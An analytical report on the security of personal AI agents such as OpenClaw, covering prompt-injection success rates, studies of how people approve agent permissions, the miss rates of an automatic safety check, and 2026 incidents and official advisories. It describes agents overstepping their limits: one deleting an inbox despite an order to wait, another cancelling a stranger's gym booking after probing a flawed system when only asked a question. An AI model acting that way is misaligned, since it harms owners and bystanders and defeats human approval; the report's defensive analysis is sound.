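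The best defence depends on the missing number, the share of requests that expose an agent to an attack. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 requests and one in 1,000 exposes it to an attack. Based on the AgentDojo results, six or seven of the 100 attacks would succeed with simple tool selection. Adding the stricter rules would reduce that to about four, but would also block roughly 8,800 harmless requests, or about 4,000 for each successful attack prevented. Few owners would accept this unless a single successful attack could be ruinous. If one request in ten exposed the agent to an attack, the stricter rules would block about 36 harmless requests for each successful attack prevented, and many more owners might find them worthwhile.

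Real attackers also choose their targets. They may ignore an agent that files receipts and spend weeks on one that controls a cryptocurrency wallet, so an average attack rate would mislead the owners of both. An attacker may also send the same hostile email to a million people. In Gray Swan's test, 0.2 percent of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and even that rate would matter if enough of the recipients had agents reading their mail.

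The experiments also did not test how owners behave. SafeClawArena's simulated users were honest and made the same requests on every platform, and no test compared people who use a chat app with people who use a programmer's terminal. The results can therefore support the claim that system access and open extensions make attacks more harmful, but they cannot show whether an easy interface leads people to install worse skills, grant wider access or approve actions they do not understand.

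## Studies of how people grant and supervise permissions

An easy interface removes most of the technical work of running an agent, but the owner still has to decide which accounts to connect, which skills to install and, if approval prompts are on, which commands to allow. Researchers have only begun to study how people make these decisions. They know more about phone owners, who faced similar decisions more than a decade earlier.

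### Permission warnings on Android

In 2011, Android showed a list of permissions before it installed an app, and the user could either accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether people noticed and understood these lists. They surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through in-app advertisements in the United States and Canada, and then interviewed and observed 25 people from the San Francisco area.

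In the survey, 17.5 percent said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app. People tend to exaggerate how careful they are, so the researchers also watched the second group install a coupon app, without telling them the study was about security. Of the 24 people who already knew how to install apps, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but did not look, and ten did not know the page listed any.

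Few people understood the permissions. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. The marking was strict, since an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones. The second group, of 25 people, also did badly. On average, they correctly explained 39 percent of the permissions of an app they had recently used. Nine of them correctly answered whether the app could send text messages without their knowledge, which is no better than guessing.

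One person who got this wrong had some Android programming experience. He did not know whether sending texts required a separate permission, so he assumed that other permissions covered it. To be sure what an app cannot do, a user has to know which permissions are missing from its list, and Android had 134. An OpenClaw owner is worse off, because a WhatsApp conversation shows no such list.

Five of the 25 people knew about the warnings and understood them fairly well. Felt and colleagues suggest that such people could protect everyone else by writing reviews, which 22 of the 25 checked before installing the coupon app. This would hardly work on ClawHub now, because fewer than 2 percent of its skills had a comment in June 2026.

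Unlike these lists, approval prompts for agents appear during a task, so the user can see what the request is for, and they appear far more often. Three people in the Android study said they had stopped reading the warnings, even though they saw one only when they installed something.

### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic has published the most data on how people respond to an agent's requests. The data come from Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked by default before changing a file or running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. The company was measuring its own product, largely among programmers, and both posts promote a feature that replaces the prompts.

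The 97 percent approval rate does not by itself show that many users approve by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do and may be right. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five would do damage. A careful user might refuse those five and 25 harmless ones, perhaps because the agent asked to install a program the user didn't need. A careless user might approve all five harmful requests and refuse 30 harmless ones. Both would have approved 97 percent. A user with perfect judgment would refuse only the harmful requests and so approve 99.5 percent.

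Telling these users apart requires knowing how often people refuse a harmful request. Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. At one point in each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. At that rate, users would approve about four of the five harmful requests in the example.

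Refusals fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention because they have to approve so much, but testers who saw more prompts may also have differed in other ways.

Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught six that the check let through, so adding human review would have raised the total only to 943.

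The testers had none of their own files at risk, and they may have assumed that nothing bad could happen in a study. People working on their own computers would probably refuse more often. The study setting seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 14 and 89 percent, but someone who does not sell the product should repeat the test.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly according to how risky the task was, and a model graded the harm.

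However, the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes how the agent intends to address the user's own problem, whereas a permission prompt may show a line of code. Users can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, so this rate does not measure vigilance, but it suggests that they read a request more closely when its subject matters to them.

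### How habits change with experience

Users who keep working with an agent tend to give it more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. According to the paper, manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may come from people changing a setting they never wanted. The comparison may also exaggerate how much individuals change, because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

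Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a shift from checking each action to stepping in when something seems unusual. This can be a sensible way to supervise a coding agent if the programmer is watching and can undo the damage. An OpenClaw owner who sends a WhatsApp message and puts the phone away does not see the steps, and interrupting the agent cannot bring back a tax folder it has already sent to a stranger.

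Many users turn off permission prompts. By June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had either bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approving something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Given the result with Anthropic's testers, the share who actually read requests carefully is probably lower than 48 percent, or else careful reading often isn't enough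 to recognize the danger.

Still, about 59 percent of these practitioners would never give a coding agent access to email or other personal information, and 56 percent would never give it superuser privileges. More than 80 percent were more willing to grant a request if the agent was in an isolated environment. A personal assistant can do little without email, so OpenClaw requests access that most of these professionals would refuse a coding agent, though they may object less to giving it to a personal assistant.

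### People without a software background

Few studies of agent permissions include people who do not work with software. The most useful is Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 Americans from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

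One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the user was asked |
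|---|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model refers some actions to the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User sets rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The first group did far better than Anthropic's testers despite having no professional software experience, but their task was easier. Each prompt described the action in plain language, with the amount or the recipient, and more than a third of the prompts should have been refused. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among dozens of routine ones. The two studies also measured different things, since a $12 insurance policy is much less serious than a destructive command.

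Yan's participants may have done slightly better than the table suggests. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many would welcome. The group refused the other six kinds of overreach 68 percent of the time.

Removing harmless prompts did not make people more selective. Seven of the ten prompts that the second group saw were overreach, and its members still approved nearly half of those. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the test is weak evidence about the effects of months of use. But it is some evidence against the idea that people will judge well as long as an agent rarely prompts them.

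The rules set in advance failed for a different reason. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the assistant was about to act, and then they usually said yes. No task required access to private information, so a "never" rule would have blocked all such access without interfering with any task, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule produced a prompt for an action that the person had said beforehand the assistant should never take, and people approved 24 of these prompts. Yan could not establish why this group approved more than the others, but setting the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

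All three groups reported that they felt in control. An owner's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a permission system is working.

The study has limits. It took about 11 minutes, and nobody could lose money or data. Participants might have looked harder at a request to read a bank account if they had connected their own. Some people also joined the third group after the random assignment had ended, but leaving them out gave a similar result.

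Another study of the general public, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), recruited 205 Americans to find out what influences their decisions about an agent's access to data. The researchers first asked about privacy concerns and then warned participants to be careful because the agent might collect incorrect or unnecessary information. The answers can therefore show what people want when they are paying attention, but not whether they would pay attention during an everyday task.

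The evidence on OpenClaw itself comes from owners' online posts. Ma and colleagues find that these owners decided what the agent could access when they installed it, rather than task by task. One ran it on a rented server to keep it away from personal files, which is a sound decision and easier than judging hundreds of commands. Another believed that the gateway accepted connections from any network by default, although Censys and Oasis had both reported the opposite. Even owners who think about security can be misinformed, and people who discuss their configuration on Reddit are unlikely to be the least technical owners.

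*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) addresses the right audience, but it compiles its list of risks from vulnerability databases, research papers, reported incidents and community feedback. Students and office workers can learn from this list what to worry about, though testing whether they can follow the advice would require watching them set up and run the agent with their own accounts.

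### Asking less often

A sandbox can remove most prompts, because the agent needs permission only to act outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84 percent in internal use. The sandboxed agent could change files only in its working folder and contact only approved servers.

The 84 percent figure measures interruptions and doesn't show how good the remaining decisions are. Yan's second group shows that people may approve much of what reaches them. But a sandbox also protects what is outside it when the owner is not paying attention. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic was arguing by July 2026 that safety should rest on fixed limits on file and network access rather than only on prompts or the model's own judgment.

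Remembering an earlier approval also reduces the number of prompts. This is fairly safe if the approval covers one exact operation, as OpenClaw's approvals do. For example, an owner could approve a receipt-filing script once and never see that request again.

About half of the Claude Code users active in June 2026 had written a standing rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which amounts to allowing almost anything. An exact rule prevents only one kind of permission prompt, so a tired user has good reason to write a broad one.

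Yan suggests that the software propose something in between. If the owner keeps approving messages to the same person, the agent could offer to stop asking about that person but keep asking about new recipients. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so the software should not treat it as a settled preference. Requiring the owner to confirm the offer partly addresses this concern, though a tired owner may confirm that too.

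### Automatic checks

Anthropic introduced its automatic check, called auto mode, on 24 March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without review. A second model reviews almost every other action, using the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain a prompt injection.

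The second model works in two steps. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, including 8.5 percent of harmless actions. A slower pass then reconsiders the blocked actions, which lowers the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4 percent but also releases some dangerous ones. Together, the two passes missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because this sample is small, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be from about 10 to 30 percent. The check also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

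In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to clean up some code does not authorize the agent to overwrite the code's history. The request "sort out my inbox" is similarly unclear about what the agent may do, and a second model has no more information than the first about what the user meant.

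Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, has since spent two weeks attacking the check with artificial cases. After Anthropic's changes, the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

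On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps too. Many users of those apps are not programmers, but the published figures cover only Claude Code and may not apply to a personal agent. In a coding project, the check can treat the project folder as safe, partly because programmers can restore earlier versions of their files. An inbox has no such boundary, and its owner can't recall a sent message.

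### Better questions

When an agent has to ask for permission, the wording and the available answers matter. Felt and colleagues recommend that warnings describe the risk rather than the technical resource. Android users learned little from "Full Internet access", while "use your data plan" describes something they might mind. For an agent, "Send your 2025 tax return to this address" would be more useful than showing the command that does it, as long as software outside the model's control writes the description.

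Salerno and colleagues add that a prompt should make clear whether the user can undo the action. They also want separate ways to refuse one action and to refuse a whole approach. An owner who denies a request to delete old emails may object to deleting those particular emails or to deleting any. If the prompt offers only "no", the agent may propose a slightly different deletion, and the owner has to notice that one too.

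Passwords should be handled differently because the agent's model rarely needs to see them. A password typed into a chat becomes part of the conversation, and OpenClaw keeps transcripts. With masked entry, the owner types the password into a separate field that hides the characters and passes it straight to the program that needs it. The software must also keep the password out of the model's text and the logs, because hiding the characters only stops people nearby from reading them on the screen.

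The web version of Claude Code applies this principle to the keys for a programmer's code repository. It keeps the keys outside the sandbox, and a separate program checks each request before attaching the right key. A hijacked agent cannot reveal the keys because it never receives them, though it can still misuse whatever access the separate program allows. The owner has no extra decisions to make. With an agent that runs in WhatsApp, however, the owner may have to leave the chat to enter the password on another page, which is less convenient.

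### When a simpler interface is safer

Adding permission settings does not necessarily give people more control. Felt and colleagues advised against letting Android users switch individual permissions on and off until users understood permissions better, because the extra settings would have complicated the interface without improving users' decisions. The researchers preferred to hide warnings about low-risk permissions and cut the list to a length that people could remember.

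OpenClaw's lists of permitted actions have a similar problem. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, they apply at four levels (the whole installation, an agent, a session and a tool), with complicated rules about which level takes precedence. An owner can easily write a valid rule that does something they didn't intend, and an audit may miss the mistake because nothing in the software is broken. A setting such as "this folder only" is less precise, but a non-technical owner is much more likely to get it right.

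Yan's third group shows that plain language and few choices are not enough to prevent overreach. The group's four rules were about as simple as such rules can be, yet they blocked the least overreach, mostly because "ask" seemed cautious but restricted nothing. A simple interface protects people when the easiest choice restricts the agent or app, as with the login that OpenClaw 2.0 requires for network installations or the camera button that Roesner and colleagues designed for phones.

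For OpenClaw, such a choice probably belongs in the guided setup, because owners already tend to decide there what the agent can reach. The setup could start the agent in a sandbox and, as Yan proposes for permission rules, preview the kinds of action a choice would cover before the owner makes it. An owner about to connect a mailbox would then see that the agent could delete messages or write to strangers, and could choose read-only access instead. Non-technical owners might still click through to full access.

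## Incident reports and the restrictions that followed

Reports from ordinary use can show the harm that results from the permissions people give agents, at least when someone notices a loss and talks about it. Studies of how people grant permissions cannot, because many owners give an agent full access and never come to harm. The best-documented cases from 2026 involve a deleted inbox, a stranger's place in a gym queue, stolen settings and a leaking website.

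### A deleted inbox

Summer Yue works at Meta on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her main inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue wrote on X that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026), writing in Fortune, says it deleted the whole inbox.

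Yue's agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, and she had removed all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in its files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports her likely explanation: the main inbox contained more text than the model could hold at once, so OpenClaw condensed the earlier conversation, and her order to wait apparently got lost. If so, testing on a smaller inbox could not have revealed the problem. Yue said she had not fully worked out the cause.

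An instruction typed into a chat protects the owner only while the model follows it and it remains in the model's context. If the agent's key to the mail service had allowed reading but not deleting, the same failure would have left her mail intact. Permission to delete mail was enough to cause this loss, even without full control of the Mac mini. Chat control did not cause the deletion, though a reliable way to stop the agent by phone might have limited it.

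### A stranger's place in the queue

In August, ABC News in Australia reported that a man it called Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, had asked OpenClaw to book him into a popular gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not enforce the limits shown on the gym's website, so it could book him months ahead.

Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent whether he could move up. The agent replied that it had found no checks on cancelling other people's reservations and had tested this on the person in first place, and "it actually went through", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*. Andrew was now third, but when he told the agent to undo the cancellation, it replied that it could not. He then had it draft an email warning the software supplier about the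 flaw, and it sent him the draft on WhatsApp, according to The Indian Express's *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*.

Later retellings exaggerated what the agent did. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* says the agent took first place for Andrew, and Tom's Hardware says it removed someone from the class itself. Both claims contradict the agent's message, which Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) also quotes from ABC's report.

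Andrew had asked a question, and the agent treated it as permission to act. No attacker was involved, and the agent did not need access to his private files. A sandbox on his computer would not have helped if the agent could still reach the booking system. An approval prompt could have prevented the harm if it had described the cancellation clearly and Andrew had refused.

### Stolen settings and an open database

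The security company Hudson Rock found that malware had copied OpenClaw files from a user's computer. The malware was a variant of Vidar, an infostealer (a program that collects passwords and other secrets). Paubox's *First infostealer malware caught stealing OpenClaw AI agent credentials* dates the theft to 13 February 2026 and notes that Vidar searched the computer for files and folders containing terms such as "token" and "private key", not for OpenClaw in particular.

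The stolen files included the gateway's access token, the keys that identify the owner's device and the file that describes the agent's character. According to The Hacker News (2026), the token could let a thief connect to the agent if its port was open to the internet. SC Media adds that the files could reveal details of the victim's private life and schedule. Hudson Rock found that the files had been stolen but did not establish that anyone had used them.

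Infostealers also take browser passwords from computers that have no agent, so the theft did not require chat control, system access or a skill store. But system access made the stolen token more valuable, as it did for the tokens leaked through CVE-2026-25253.

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, leaked data because of a faulty database setting. Researchers at the security company Wiz report in *Hacking Moltbook* that they found a database key in the code the site sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is safe to publish if the database has rules about which records each visitor may see. Moltbook's database had none, so the key gave access to login tokens for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook had fixed it by 01:00 the next day.

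Confining an agent to a sandbox would not have protected its Moltbook token. However, some of the private messages contained OpenAI keys that agents had shared with one another, which they could not have done without access to those keys. Outsiders could also edit posts, so they could have placed prompt injections where thousands of agents would read them.

Moltbook's founder said he had left all the coding to AI. Wiz concludes that AI has made software easier to build but has not made it equally easy to build securely. Li and colleagues make a similar argument about accessible agents, but here the inexperienced person was the developer, not the user. Wiz proposes that AI tools turn on the missing database rules by default, which would not make building a site any harder.

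| Case | Loss or exposure | Closest source | What the harm required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted inbox, February 2026 | More than 200 emails | Yue's own posts | Permission to delete mail |
| Stolen settings, 13 February 2026 | Gateway token, device keys and the agent's personal files | Hudson Rock | Malware that could read the owner's files; none of the three features |
| Gym waiting list, August 2026 | A stranger's place in the queue | Andrew, through ABC News | An agent able to act on an outside service, and a flaw in that service |
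| Moltbook, found 31 January 2026 | Agents' tokens, email addresses and private messages exposed | Wiz | A faulty database setting; none of the three features |

None of the four cases depended on a skill store or a chat app. Chat did matter in the December 2025 incident that OpenClaw itself reported, in which its agent posted a listing of the owner's home directory in a group chat. That leak required both access to the files and a connection to other people.

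Yue and Andrew both work in the AI industry, so their cases do not support the idea that the main danger comes from giving people without technical skills access to AI agents. The cases can't rule it out either, since less technical owners may be less likely to notice a problem or know where to report it.

### What a few cases can show

Nobody knows how often agents cause losses, partly because there is no reliable count of users. Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026) cites OpenClaw itself for the figure of more than three million users. If one user in 1,000 had suffered a serious loss, there would be about 3,000 victims. A handful of press reports is consistent with that rate or a much lower one. Such totals can also be misleading. Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, for example, belonged to only about 17,000 people.

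News coverage also favours certain stories. Reporters covered an alignment researcher losing control of her own agent, but they probably wouldn't have covered an accountant who lost the same emails. Repetition can also make a case look better confirmed than it is. Nearly everything published about the gym comes from ABC's report, and the removed gym member has not come forward. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) is an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, so it adds no independent evidence to Yue's account.

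Hudson Rock and Wiz both sell security services, so they benefit when people worry about such incidents. Wiz's findings are better supported than Hudson Rock's because the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found the same flaw independently and Moltbook fixed it. Hudson Rock also predicts that criminals will build tools specifically for stealing agents' files. That is plausible, but one infection is little evidence for it.

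The cases also over-represent accidents compared with attacks. Yue could see her emails disappearing, whereas a successful prompt injection may leave no sign. None of the four cases is a confirmed prompt injection or an infection by a ClawHub skill, but that doesn't mean such losses are rare, especially since ClawHavoc's malware was designed to steal unnoticed.

### What institutions advised

On 19 February, Microsoft (2026) said that OpenClaw was unsuitable for an ordinary personal or work computer and that for most organisations the right decision may be not to use it at all. It advised those who want to try it to run it on a separate device or a virtual machine (a simulated computer), give it its own accounts and no sensitive data, check its stored instructions for changes, and reinstall it regularly. Microsoft suggested its own security products for much of this work, but the basic precautions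 do not require them.

Following this advice would reduce the damage from most attacks, but an agent without access to its owner's accounts cannot manage their email. Setting up a virtual machine is also hard for the people an easy interface is meant to attract. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced Windows features that would let developers restrict an agent's process to certain files and networks. If developers adopt them, owners could get some of this protection without setting it up themselves.

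China's national computer emergency response team issued an alert about OpenClaw on 10 March, at the height of the craze. China Daily (2026) reports that the team called the default security settings "extremely fragile". Government agencies and state-owned companies also told staff not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Reuters, citing two sources, describes these notices as warnings. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), citing unnamed people, reports an outright ban for some employees, including some at state-run banks. The reported ban also covered personal phones on the employer's network. Staff who already used OpenClaw at work had to report it, according to heise online's *AI bot hype in China*.

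Because these notices were internal, outsiders cannot tell whether every employer imposed the same rule. Reuters reports that several local governments were promoting OpenClaw, so the restrictions did not amount to a national rejection of it. The industry ministry issued its own security guidelines, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, reports that on 22 March the emergency response team and the Cyberspace Security Association of China published recommendations for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers.

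Shanghai Jian Qiao University also warned its users about people who had begun charging to install agents during the craze. An untrustworthy installer could plant malware or copy the owner's keys before the agent was used. Easier installation would make owners safer in this respect, because fewer of them would need to hire someone.

The Dutch data protection authority warned on 12 February of major security risks in agents such as OpenClaw. The Dutch government cited this warning in an answer to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The government also pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of models with high-impact capabilities to identify and reduce systemic risks. It said that high autonomy and the ability to interact with other software and hardware could create such risks. This requirement applies to model developers, so it does not directly fix an unsafe default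 in an agent that uses someone else's model.

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States issued joint guidance on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests they consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process before giving it to an agent. In one hypothetical example of a confused deputy, an attacker uses a procurement agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments.

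Singapore was more willing to accept OpenClaw with safeguards. In its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore advises individuals to keep it off devices with sensitive data, run it under a restricted account, install skills only from sources they can verify, and apply updates promptly. It advises organisations to use several agents with narrow permissions instead of one with broad access, require human approval for irreversible actions, and test that the approval step works before deployment. It says software should enforce these approvals because instructions to the model are not enough.

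### Would the advice have prevented the losses?

Singapore's last recommendation addresses what went wrong for Yue. Her instruction to wait was only text given to the model, but an approval step in the mail software would still have worked after OpenClaw condensed the conversation. Using a separate computer, as Microsoft advises, would not by itself have saved her emails, because the agent could delete them from any machine connected to her account.

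Running the agent on a separate computer might have prevented the infostealer theft if the owner had picked up the malware during ordinary browsing. Changing keys regularly, which Singapore also recommends, would at least have limited how long stolen keys worked. Neither measure would have protected Moltbook's database, though agents without valuable keys could not have revealed any in their messages.

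The gym case is harder to prevent with general advice. Most people would consider booking a class low-risk and non-sensitive, so Andrew could have followed the joint guidance and still ended up removing someone from the waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to the case on 11 August with more specific advice. It recommends that people review and approve an agent's actions, especially those involving outside services or other users. It also tells online services to check who is making a request and to look for flaws in their software, since agents may find and exploit them quickly. The advice to services matters because a dishonest member could have exploited the gym's software just as well without an agent.

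Nobody appears to have measured whether these warnings or bans changed how people used agents. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) reports that people on Chinese resale sites began charging to uninstall OpenClaw. Some users evidently wanted to get rid of it, but they may have been reacting to news coverage, high running costs or disappointment with the software. Censys counted similar numbers of exposed instances in March and October, so there is no clear sign that owners became more careful.

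Microsoft's advice includes a search that lists an employer's computers that have run OpenClaw in the past 30 days under any of its last three names. An employer could measure the effect of its own ban on these computers fairly easily by running the search before the ban and again some time after. The search would miss staff who moved the agent to a personal laptop, where the employer might have less control over work data.

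### Accepting the risk for oneself

Defenders of open agents can reply that informed adults are entitled to take risks on their own machines. People already run scripts from the internet and give programs administrator rights, and an owner may reasonably decide that a useful assistant is worth the risk of losing some files. Krebs on Security (2026) describes agents as popular with developers and IT workers, who can judge the danger better than most people. A ban would deny them the benefits to protect others who can choose not to use agents.

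Singapore's media and technology regulator partly accepts this argument. In a case study that the cybersecurity agency quotes, the regulator says that accepting the risks of broader access "should be an intentional decision", rather than the result of overlooking the default settings. By that standard, an owner who leaves OpenClaw on its permissive default without knowing what it allows has not made an informed choice. A clear explanation during setup would help, though Yue's case suggests that even an expert may not foresee how an agent will fail.

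The argument is strongest when the owner bears the whole loss. Someone who runs an agent on a spare computer, with copies of their own files and no connected accounts, puts little at risk that belongs to anyone else. Microsoft recommends a similar setup, and respect for personal choice gives no reason to forbid it. But most owners want the agent to read their mail and act on websites, which can harm other people too.

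The gym member whose place the agent cancelled had not agreed to any risk and had no way to protect themselves. IBTimes UK reports that the relevant Australian offences require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised, which would be hard to show when the owner had only asked a question. It reports no charges. Losing a place in a queue is a minor harm, but Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says billions of agents could soon act for people, and even rare harms of this kind would then affect many strangers.

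An owner's correspondents are in a similar position. A friend who emails about an illness has trusted the owner with the information, but not necessarily an agent that might include it in a message to someone else. People have always been able to forward private emails, but an agent adds to the risk because it can disclose them without the owner's knowledge, including emails written years before the owner installed it.

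Employers have a stronger claim to refuse, because an employee cannot accept a risk on behalf of a company or its customers. This justifies a rule against connecting work accounts to a personal agent. The reported Chinese ban on personal phones is harder to justify if the phone holds no work data, but it applied to phones on the employer's network, where a compromised device might reach other machines. An employee could still run the agent at home without putting the employer at risk, as long as the agent had no access to work accounts or files.
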